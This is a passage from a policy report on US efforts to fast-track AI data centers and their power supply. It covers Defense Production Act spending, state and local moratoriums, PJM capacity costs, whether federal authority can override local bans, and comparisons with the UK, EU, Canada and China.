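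CSIS recommends that the government first identify the factories that matter most to defense, then provide faster permits and section 303 money for power projects that directly serve them. Determination 2026-09 does not link power projects to defense factories, so a power plant far from any such factory could qualify. Identifying the factories would take work, because the Defense Department often does not know who supplies its suppliers. The department's earlier spending under the act was more specific, such as $45.5 million for the metals company Arconic to make high-purity aluminum.

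The American Gas Foundation supported the CSIS study, which is a reason for some caution about its call for more pipelines, but less about its account of where the metal plants are. Several experts told the researchers that military budgets would probably limit weapons production well before energy did.

### Criticism of the spending

Grabow, writing for Cato, argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize industries they favor. Recent history mostly supports him. In 2022 the Biden administration invoked the act for grid equipment and clean energy, and the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input How Defense Production Act Could Support National Security Strengthening* linked the move to Biden's commitment to clean energy. Trump has used the act for coal, gas and oil. Both presidents included transformers, which suggests that concern about the shortage of grid equipment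 is more than partisan.

The administration responds that it is spending money Congress provided for this purpose. A White House official told Utility Dive that the determinations let the Energy Department use funds from the 2025 budget law to strengthen the grid and provide reliable, affordable power. Wright defended the coal funding as necessary for national security. The head of the National Mining Association agreed, citing coal's value to the military and AI, according to E&E News' *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*.

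Congress approved the $1 billion but did not choose the projects. The $50 million limit and the notices to its committees were supposed to let it check how presidents used section 303, but Trump waived both. The waivers make it harder to answer suspicions of favoritism, such as those raised by Roll Call's October report that the money was going to projects with Republican backing.

The Oakland terminal is the hardest project to defend as a response to an energy shortage. It may help allies such as Japan and South Korea, but exporting coal adds no electricity to the American grid. Grabow's criticism is weaker for the Alaska line because its military users are known. Lawmakers could use the act's next extension, due by December 11, to restore a spending limit that a president cannot waive alone.

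## State and local bans and the case for overriding them, 2026

State and local governments decide zoning applications and state air permits, even when a president issues emergency orders or offers federal money. In 2026 a growing number of states and towns stopped granting these approvals to data centers. The largest step came on July 14, when New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium.

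### New York and other states

For up to a year, Hochul's Executive Order 62 stops the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. The pause covers pending applications that the agency had not yet deemed complete, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*. They must wait until the state's utility department has studied the effects of large data centers as a group. The hypothetical 300-megawatt campus could not get its air permit in New York during the pause.

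Hochul said demand from AI threatened to raise electricity bills and drain the state's energy (SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026)). Her order also aimed to keep New Yorkers from paying for power lines to data centers that might never open. By May 2026, large loads totaling nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in New York, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025 (DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026)).

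On June 4, state legislators passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul had not signed it when she issued her narrower order. The next day, Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" and demanded that she reverse it. She refused within hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*.

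By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only those in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed (Long and Webb, 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). Two governors acted without legislation. In August, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania restricted data centers by executive order after his proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). Greg Abbott of Texas, who usually supports Trump, announced a moratorium until regulators had audited the power and water use of all projects (NOTUS, *Trump Is Losing the Battle With Public Opinion on Data Centers*).

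### Local pauses and the November votes

More than 300 communities in 44 states had adopted moratoriums or bans by September, including one in five Georgia counties, according to Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), an opinion piece by two former senators. That is less than 1 percent of the country's more than 38,000 county, city and township governments, though developers have no interest in most of the others. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) finds that most local moratoriums are temporary, giving officials time to write standards.

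Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to figures from the tracking project Data Center Watch in GlobeSt's *Community resistance drives new data center legislation* (2026). That total includes both cancelled projects and projects delayed by a few months. NOTUS puts the chance of cancellation at roughly 50 percent for a project that faces local opposition, but some of those projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or money.

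On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, divides the results this way:

| Result | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
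| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezonings and other steps toward construction | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

The only result that favored developers was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters had also chosen limits in all six local contests earlier in the year. Three more measures were due for a vote in December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

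Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, and about half of the measures were in Ohio. Towns tend to hold such votes after a developer makes an unpopular proposal, so the results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll is a better guide. It found that 57 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their community and 33 percent approved of rapid construction, according to Particle.news' *Congress Proposes Laws to Shield Communities From Rapid AI Data-Center Buildout*. This split is much less lopsided than the ballot results. In the same poll, 77 percent feared that AI would raise electricity costs.

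### How a forecast becomes a charge

The best evidence on electricity costs comes from PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, which serves more than 67 million people. PJM runs a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in a future year. A data center can raise today's bills through this market before it opens:

1. Utilities tell PJM which large loads they expect, and PJM includes them in its forecast of peak demand up to three years ahead.
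2. PJM adds a reserve in case plants fail or demand runs high. Its target for the 2027/2028 auction was 20 percent.
3. Plant owners offer capacity, and PJM buys the cheapest offers first. All sellers in an area normally get the same price, set where supply meets PJM's demand curve.
4. PJM bills the companies that supply customers, and they pass on the cost.

If the hypothetical campus told a Virginia utility to expect 300 megawatts in 2027, PJM would try to buy about 360. The effect on the price matters more than the extra purchase, because everyone pays that price. PJM bought about 134,500 megawatts in the 2027/2028 auction, so a $10 increase in the daily price per megawatt would cost customers almost $500 million a year. Customers would still owe that money if the developer later canceled. Developers also sometimes ask several utilities about the same project, which can put it in the forecast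 more than once. Sofi notes that PJM now screens large requests for duplicates.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated how much data centers added to the last four auctions. The table combines its figures from *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and *Market Monitor Report* (2026) with prices from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Each delivery year starts on June 1.

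| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Share due to data centers | New data center load in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 4,654 megawatts |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 7,892 megawatts |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 13,018 megawatts |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 16,436 megawatts |

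The price for 2024/2025 had been only $28.92.

When the monitor recalculated the 2027/2028 auction without data centers, planned ones accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion difference. The estimate depends heavily on two assumptions with opposite effects. Holding supply mostly fixed inflates it, because the lower prices without data centers might have led some owners to close plants or never build them. The auction's price cap and floor, which came from a complaint by Shapiro, reduce it, because the cap held down the actual price and the floor kept the recalculated price from falling further. The monitor estimates that total charges would have been $26.3 billion without the limits.

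PJM has not adopted the monitor's estimates, and it disputed the monitor's work on an earlier auction. PJM (2024) complained that the monitor's past recommendations would have raised the cost of the 2025/2026 auction from $14.7 billion to $20.8 billion, which it called "a serious credibility challenge" to the monitor's claim that prices should have been lower. This objection concerns the monitor's consistency on market rules and does not show that the data center estimate is wrong. PJM fell 6,517 megawatts short of its target in the 2027/2028 auction, and its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data center load combined with global supply chain problems. The new data center load in the forecast was twice the shortfall.

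New Jersey's regulator adds that nobody wants to invest in new plants while data center growth and PJM's rules are uncertain. If so, the unreliable forecasts raise prices in two ways, by inflating demand and by discouraging supply.

Capacity charges are only part of an electricity bill. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The monitor attributes $11.11 of the $114.50 to data centers' effect on capacity charges. Most of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which jumped during the January cold. Data centers may have raised that price too, but the $11.11 does not include any such effect.

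The monitor wants to require data centers to either bring their own new power plants or accept being cut off first when supply is short. It has proposed a separate auction in which data centers would sign 15-year contracts with new plants. Other customers would not be part of those contracts.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. In July, Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had also signed, according to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026).

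The pledge is voluntary, so a household whose bill rises cannot sue Google for breaking it. The pledge does not change the rules of the capacity market, and it came too late for charges that PJM's auctions had already fixed through May 2028. Sofi notes that no single institution could enforce it in full, because federal regulators and grid operators handle wholesale costs while states set most retail rates. A company that keeps its promise by buying power from an existing plant leaves less for everyone else, so the monitor insists on new plants.

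States have started to write similar promises into law. In April, 27 states were advancing bills that would make developers cover their energy costs and report their usage, according to Scarboro and Miller's *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers* (2026). California, Ohio and Utah had already enacted laws that go further than the pledge. A bill in Congress would make states consider charging large customers for all the new generation and transmission they need, but states could reject the idea, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

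### The security argument for overriding local bans

Former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, call outright bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security". They note that China plans to double its data center capacity by 2030 while American communities refuse to build. They want Congress to pass a single national framework for AI, and they want federal and state agencies to speed up permits.

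Support for the security argument extends beyond Republicans and lobbyists. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Politico that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China".

The argument for overriding local bans has some merit when the bans are considered together. No county has a reason to weigh the nation's computing needs against its own water supply, so hundreds of individually sensible refusals could add up to a national shortage of computing capacity. A rejected developer can move to another county, but it may have to start again with a new grid study and lose years.

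But a one-year pause in New York is far from an existential threat, and most local pauses are also temporary. Chambliss and Conrad respond to concerns about bills by saying the pledge ensures that developers will pay, but the pledge is voluntary and cannot ensure that.

Some local officials accept the security argument without federal pressure. In spring 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre data center project despite protests, citing its economic and national security benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

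### Can a president override a ban alone?

Trump's legal tools for overriding state moratoriums look weaker than Overcash (2026) suggests in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, which argues that he already has the tools and only needs to use them.

The Defense Production Act can move a purchase order up a factory's queue or help pay for a transformer, but none of its provisions grants a zoning approval. The best argument for using it against a local ban relies on section 707, which protects companies from "damages or penalties" for complying with an order under the act. If the Defense Department ordered computing from a particular campus, the developer could argue that the county cannot fine it for building without a permit. A court would probably answer that the developer could supply the same computing from a site where construction was legal.

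A partial precedent dates from April 2020, when Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep meatpacking plants open while local health officials were closing some of them. The Agriculture Department never issued the plants a binding order, so no court had to decide whether such an order would have overridden a local closure.

An executive order that simply declared local bans void would be weaker still, because it would rest on no statute, like Truman's steel seizure.

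A developer may be able to avoid a county ban by building on federal land. A pause like New York's is a bigger obstacle because it applies to state environmental permits, which tenants on federal land usually still need.

The Clean Air Act gives the federal government some leverage over state air permits, though not over zoning. It requires a decision within a year on a complete application for a large new source of pollution, and the EPA can step in if a state stops running its permit program properly. Hochul's order is probably safe because it lasts a year at most and exempts applications that were already complete. A permanent refusal to issue air permits to data centers would be much riskier for a state.

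Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no relevant law. The federal government or a developer could sue New York on this ground, but the state's moratorium treats a developer from Buffalo the same as one from California. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A moratorium regulates only construction inside the state, so it should be easier to defend. It would be harder to defend if the state made an exception for data centers that served only its own residents.

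FERC's efforts to standardize connections for large loads would not help much in Texas. The state's pause covers new grid connections, according to Chambliss and Conrad, but most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

### What Congress could do

Congress could override local bans. Data centers serve customers across state lines, so Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce almost certainly covers them. A note by the law firm Bracewell (2026) cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents, and Christian Britschgi in Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

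These laws offer stronger and weaker models for overriding state and local governments. Once FERC approves an interstate gas pipeline, the company can take the land it needs, even if a state owns it. For power lines, a 2005 law let FERC approve a route in certain areas if a state withheld approval for more than a year. An appeals court ruled in 2009 that this did not cover routes the state had rejected, and Congress amended the law in 2021 to include them. Under the 1996 act, the mildest of the three, a town can still reject a cell tower, but it must do so within a reasonable time, in writing and with substantial evidence, and it cannot ban mobile service altogether.

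The telecommunications model would suit data centers best, because it would let a county reject a bad site but not impose an indefinite moratorium. Under any model, Congress could not order county officials to issue permits, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not make state and local officials carry out federal programs. Congress would instead have to give the decision to a federal agency or the courts, or let developers build without the permit.

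By the end of November 2026, Congress had not come close to overriding state and local bans on data centers. In 2025 the House passed a ban on state and local AI rules, which Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, interprets as covering data centers, but the Senate removed it. Even the bill Trump requested in December 2025 to override state AI laws was supposed to leave state rules on data centers in place. The Protect American AI Act, a 2026 bill, would have limited lawsuits over environmental reviews of data centers but not changed zoning rules. The House Judiciary Committee dropped it from consideration after Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law" (Daily Caller News Foundation). Another proposal, by Representative Nick Begich and Senator Tom Cotton, would exempt data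 centers with off-grid power from federal electricity rules but not from local ones.

A week after the November votes, Overcash was still urging the administration to act. Until then, Trump had responded to the bans mostly with rhetoric. On August 31 he posted that communities that reject data centers will "end up being backwards and poor".

### The case for leaving it to the states

States argue that land use has always been their responsibility and that their residents bear the noise, the water use and much of the cost. The D.C. Circuit took the states' traditional role seriously in the Campbell case, even though the federal law involved has an emergency clause. Residents can also vote out a county board that approves a bad project, but they cannot vote out an Energy Department official.

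Britschgi is sympathetic to developers but thinks federalism is their best hope. While decisions stay local, a developer turned away in Ohio can still go to Box Elder County. Housing developers have had some success asking state legislatures to overrule towns, but he sees little chance of that for data centers, because governors are siding with the towns. A single national decision made in the current mood might well be a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, partly because of the dangers of AI itself, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has endorsed the idea.

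This is a good argument against a federal law that sets one rule for every site. It is weaker against a narrow law for a few sites with a proven defense purpose, because such a law would leave local control in place almost everywhere.

Some members of Congress want to rule out even that unless Congress approves it. In August 2026 Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026). It would forbid federal agencies to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local authority over data centers on non-federal land, or to make federal money for a data center depend on giving up that authority. The bill would block every route a president might try alone on private land, though a later Congress could still pass an override. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* makes a similar proposal aimed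 at emergency powers.

A bill from Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would limit companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centers and require developers to sign agreements with local communities before receiving federal tax incentives. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) calls the odds slim for any of the data center bills then before Congress, including Bresnahan's and the Sanders moratorium. Unless one passes, a developer on private land will usually have to challenge a local ban in state court under ordinary zoning law.

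## Security and data center approval outside the United States

In England, a minister can take a data center application away from a local council and approve it under ordinary planning law, without an emergency. No US president can do this. The European Union and Canada also want faster approvals. Both cite sovereignty, meaning control over data and computing that a foreign government or company could otherwise access or cut off, but most of the legal grounds are economic.

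| | Legal trigger | What the faster route skips | Who can challenge it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National significance, mainly economic | The council's decision | Anyone with a sufficient interest, usually within six weeks | In force |
| European Union | The single market and industrial competitiveness | Separate permits for work common to a whole zone | Residents and environmental groups, in national courts | Proposed |
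| Canada | National interest, which can include security | The federal decision on whether a project may go ahead | Indigenous peoples and others, in court | In force, with no data center listed by mid-October |
| China | State economic and energy planning | Disputes over location, which planners settle in advance | Residents can sue, but courts answer to the Communist Party | In force since 2022 |

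### The United Kingdom

The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure on September 12, 2024. It was the first new designation in nearly a decade, according to CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*. Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024) lists the benefits as a dedicated government team, priority access to the security services and coordinated help in an emergency such as a cyberattack, but not planning approval.

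Ministers used the same announcement to promote a multibillion-pound data center in Hertfordshire, north of London. Lennighan (2024) pointed out in *UK classes data centres as critical infrastructure as investment grows* that the project had little to do with the designation. The local council gave it outline permission four months later, without help from the national route described below.

Other councils refused data centers. In July 2024, days after Labour won the general election, Deputy Prime Minister Angela Rayner took over a developer's appeals against two of these refusals, at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire and Iver in Buckinghamshire. She approved both in 2025, finding that the need for data centers outweighed the harm to protected countryside around London. Ministers can also use the power to take over appeals to block a project, as the previous government did in 2023 when it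 refused a larger data center on the Iver site.

Rayner granted permission for the 90-megawatt Iver project in July 2025 without a full environmental impact assessment. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, sued the next month. In January 2026, the government conceded that the permission should be quashed because of a flaw in how it had decided that no assessment was necessary. By then, eighteen months had passed since Rayner took over the case, and a full assessment might well have taken less time.

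Since then, large data center projects in England have had another route to approval. The Planning Act 2008 lets ministers decide applications for nationally significant infrastructure, such as power stations and major roads, but it did not originally cover data centers. According to UK Parliament's *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025), the government announced in October 2025 that it would let data center developers ask for this route. The justification was economic, and in the committee debate on the regulations the minister spoke of meeting "the needs of a modern economy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

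If the minister accepts the request, a single consent order can cover planning permission, changes to roads and the compulsory purchase of land, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centres now nationally significant infrastructure projects* explains. A private developer could therefore take land from an owner who refuses to sell. Trump's energy emergency and his data center order gave American developers nothing comparable.

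Members of the House of Lords worried about local democracy. One peer objected that Parliament could not judge the change properly because the government had not published the policy statement that would guide decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025)). The minister replied that a draft would follow soon after the regulations took effect and would set out any size thresholds, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulations contain no size thresholds (Mondaq's *Data centres and the NSIP regime*), whereas Order 14318 sets one at 100 megawatts.

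The national route may not be quick either. The examination, recommendation and minister's decision can take about a year, and developers often spend longer than that preparing an application. These data centers must still leave nature in a better state than before, under rules set out in *NSIPs*, by the environment department (Defra). Opponents can still ask a court to review the minister's decision, though a 2025 planning law gives them fewer attempts to get a weak case heard.

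The UK government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025. Officials choose places with access to a lot of power, help developers with grid connections and planning, and offer cheaper electricity in parts of Scotland and northern England where the grid has power to spare. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the national fusion laboratory. A data center in a zone still needs planning permission, but the help with getting electricity addresses the delay that matters most to many developers.

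### The European Union

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. It was still going through the legislature in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years.

In making the sovereignty argument, the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. It adds that foreign laws can require those companies to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt service.

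The legal basis is narrower than the argument, because the Commission relies on treaty articles about the single market and industrial competitiveness. It could hardly have relied on national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The Commission has also proposed a law to speed up permits for defense projects, but it deals with commercial data centers separately.

The proposal's rules on government purchases come closer to a security claim. They would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four levels of protection from foreign control, with the higher levels for work important to "public order". The Commission cites an exception for public order in world trade rules on government purchasing. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), written for a technology industry group, calls the proposal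 discriminatory.

The faster permits, by contrast, do not depend on who owns the data center. An American company could build in one of the new zones and finish sooner, even though the Commission complains that such companies remain subject to American law. More data centers in Europe would ease the shortage of computing but would not by themselves reduce dependence on foreign providers.

The permitting plan has four steps:

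1. Each country where companies are building data centers designates at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. It considers the power supply and prefers land that has been built on before.
2. The country carries out the planning and environmental assessments that apply to the zone as a whole.
3. It issues a baseline permit for the approvals that data centers there commonly need. Permits for specific installations and grid connections are separate.
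4. A developer applies for whatever the baseline permit does not cover, and officials have at most 12 months to decide on a complete application.

Biden's Order 14141 also used one broad study followed by shorter site reviews. This method saves time if the broad study is good and the sites are similar. It works less well for the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus, whose gas turbines would probably need their own permit. EU law always requires a full environmental impact assessment for a power plant with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more. The turbines would exceed that threshold because generating 300 megawatts of electricity takes well over 300 megawatts of heat.

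Every data center in a zone would also count as a "strategic project" under another pending law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025). The Commission says this law would not change the EU's environmental directives. Strategic projects would get three advantages, which the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025) sets out:

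- **Public interest:** officials would treat the project as being in the public interest and could find that interest "overriding". EU law lets a government approve damage to a protected habitat only if the project has an overriding public interest, there is no alternative and someone compensates for the damage. The new status helps with only the first of these tests.
- **Silence as consent:** if an agency misses a deadline, an intermediate step counts as approved. This does not apply to projects that need an environmental impact assessment, or in countries whose law has no such principle, and the final decision must always be explicit.
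- **Faster courts:** judges would hear disputes under the quickest procedure that national law already offers.

These are modest compared with the 14-day reviews at the US Interior Department. Critics worry more about how officials will treat projects labeled strategic. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, argues in its *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026) that authorities tend to rush assessments for such projects, citing experience with a 2024 law on raw materials. Euronews (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, another campaign group, accuses the Commission of using an energy crisis to justify deregulation that would benefit technology and fossil fuel companies. Trump's critics make much the same complaint about his energy emergency.

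The member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill proposed deleting the strategic category. A senior Commission official objected that processing every project at the same speed would endanger "those that are truly strategic", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. The objection is sensible, but the Commission weakened it by classifying every data center in a zone as strategic, regardless of what it computes.

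The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026), published on September 30, sets out the position national governments agreed. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports that the governments want a closed list of strategic project types, longer time limits and a change to a clause on which arguments people can raise in court. The change to the clause is meant to comply with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public rights to information, participation and access to courts on environmental matters. Parliament adopted its own position on November 25 by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, so the two sides still have to negotiate.

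The timetable for the cloud and AI act is even slower. If the act took effect at the end of 2027, countries would have until mid-2028 to designate their zones, and a developer who applied then might wait until mid-2029 for a permit. One of Europe's largest planned AI campuses, near Paris, is supposed to be operating by 2028, so it will have to rely on French procedures. Its backers, who include the French AI company Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in May 2025 that it would have a capacity of up to 1,400 megawatts and that construction would start in the second half of 2026.

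Local opposition could slow European projects too. In an essay summarized by AI Policy Bulletin (2026), Salvatore d'Ambrosio cites the American backlash and urges EU lawmakers to give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce.

### Canada

Canada's Building Canada Act comes closest to fast-tracking projects on security grounds. It lets the cabinet list a project as being in the national interest, and the factors the cabinet can consider include the country's autonomy, resilience and security, as well as economic benefits and Indigenous interests. The act became law on June 26, 2025, according to Aird & Berlis' *Bill C-5 and the Building Canada Act*.

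Officials normally study a project before deciding whether to approve it. Once the cabinet has listed a project, however, the act treats the required federal findings as favorable, and the remaining review mostly determines the conditions of approval. The cabinet can also exempt a listed project from specified federal laws, as Mondaq's *Fast Tracking Canada's Future* explains.

As of October 19, 2026, no data center was listed in the schedule to the Government of Canada's *Building Canada Act* (2025). The schedule contained one project, an oil pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast. The government had taken more than 15 months to list any project.

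The Canadian government wants data centers. In September 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney asked the office that handles major projects to help develop a "Canadian sovereign cloud", according to The Logic's *Carney's first five major projects aren't new*. The federal industry department's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invites proposals for sites above 100 megawatts and prefers ones with Indigenous participation, but it does not replace any permits.

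Listing might not help most data centers much, because provinces control land use and most electricity decisions. The hypothetical campus is an exception because of its turbines. A new fossil fuel plant of 200 megawatts or more normally needs a federal impact assessment, which the cabinet could speed up.

The main legal check is the Canadian government's constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples when a decision could affect their rights. The Building Canada Act requires this consultation before the government lists a project (Government of Canada, *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act*, 2026). The government began considering its first group of projects in June 2026, including a nuclear waste site in Ontario, but an official stressed that it had not yet decided to list them (CP24, *Ottawa set to announce first national interest projects in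 territories*, 2026).

The duty to consult Indigenous nations does not give them a veto, but courts enforce it. In 2018 a federal appeals court canceled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, partly because consultation had been inadequate, and the government took almost ten months to approve it again. Nine First Nations challenged the Building Canada Act in July 2025.

The same dispute has arisen over data centers not listed under the act. In December 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a campus in northern Alberta that could eventually use 7,500 megawatts. A month later the chief of the nearby Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected that nobody had consulted his people. The cabinet would have to deal with that objection before listing such a project.

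### China

China decides where much of its computing should go before developers apply. In 2022 its planners approved eight national computing hubs under the Eastern Data, Western Computing program. The western hubs, such as those in Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, have cheaper land and more spare electricity than the coast. Developers can train AI models far from users, but services that need an instant response are better placed near the eastern cities.

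China's data center hub program is an economic and energy policy, though it also serves the country's wish to rely less on foreign technology. Developers still need energy and environmental approvals, and officials have used efficiency rules to keep data centers out of crowded cities like Beijing. The state-owned company China Mobile opened a large AI data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, in April 2024, about two years after planners approved the hubs. But planners had made it easy to build in western China without making sure there would be enough customers, and by 2025 many data centers there were running far below capacity.

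### How American practice differs

American presidents rely on old emergency and defense laws partly because new ones are hard to pass. A British or Canadian government with enough votes in Parliament has little reason to stretch a law from 1935 or 1950. Canada's government introduced its bill on June 6, 2025, and it became law 20 days later, while Congress took about 15 months to pass the US chip exemption.

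Passing a law in public also gives opponents a chance to change it. Canadian lawmakers amended their bill so that the cabinet cannot set aside the Indian Act, and European governments asked for longer deadlines. Trump's energy emergency declaration took effect the day he signed it, and opponents could only challenge it in court afterward.

The American approach can still leave more local control than England's. New York's governor could stop air permits for large data centers despite Trump's objections. If an English council refused a data center campus, a minister could decide the appeal, and the developer could bypass the council entirely if the government accepted the campus as nationally significant.

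## What speed gained and which checks were removed

Cutting a review short helps a developer only if the review would have been the last step to finish. For many large AI data centers, equipment or a grid connection takes longer.

### How long reviews and equipment take

Full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took a median of about three and a half years, according to the White House's environmental office, and by 2024 the median had fallen to a little over two years. But few projects need a full statement. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of federal reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1 percent were impact statements.

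Lawsuits over federal reviews are rare overall but common for big projects. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race found about one lawsuit for every 450 federal reviews between 2001 and 2013. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford studied large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had challenged 28 percent of them in court, including nearly two thirds of the solar farms.

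There seems to be no official count of how many data centers trigger federal review. Most are on private land, where many can avoid that review.

A large gas turbine can take up to seven years to get, and some transformers more than four, much longer than the year allowed for an environmental assessment. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that its largest new data center customers might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

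Federal review probably delays data centers more by slowing the power lines that serve them than by slowing the data centers themselves. Developers proposed SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona that crosses federal land, in 2006 and began building it in 2023. Faster review of such lines could help many data centers, but it would do little for a campus already waiting for its transformers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

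The best-documented case of a data center avoiding ordinary review involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. It opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024 and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permit. County officials maintained that the turbines did not need one, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, released thermal images showing more than 30 in operation.

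Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk's Memphis AI hub operates gas turbines without air permits* reports that the turbines emit an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

Air quality measurements in Memphis were mixed. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 3 percent after June 2024, while peak levels right around the site rose by 79 percent. The city paid for two days of air tests in June 2025 and called the results "definitive and reassuring". Krystal Pollitt, a Yale epidemiologist quoted by the Memphis news outlet MLK50 (2025), thought the tests were badly designed because the wind was not carrying the emissions toward the monitors.

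In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

### The Southaven power plant

xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company described its plans to the state's environmental department on July 25, 2025. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits, as NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts. The department considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months. The turbines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs'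 description in a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

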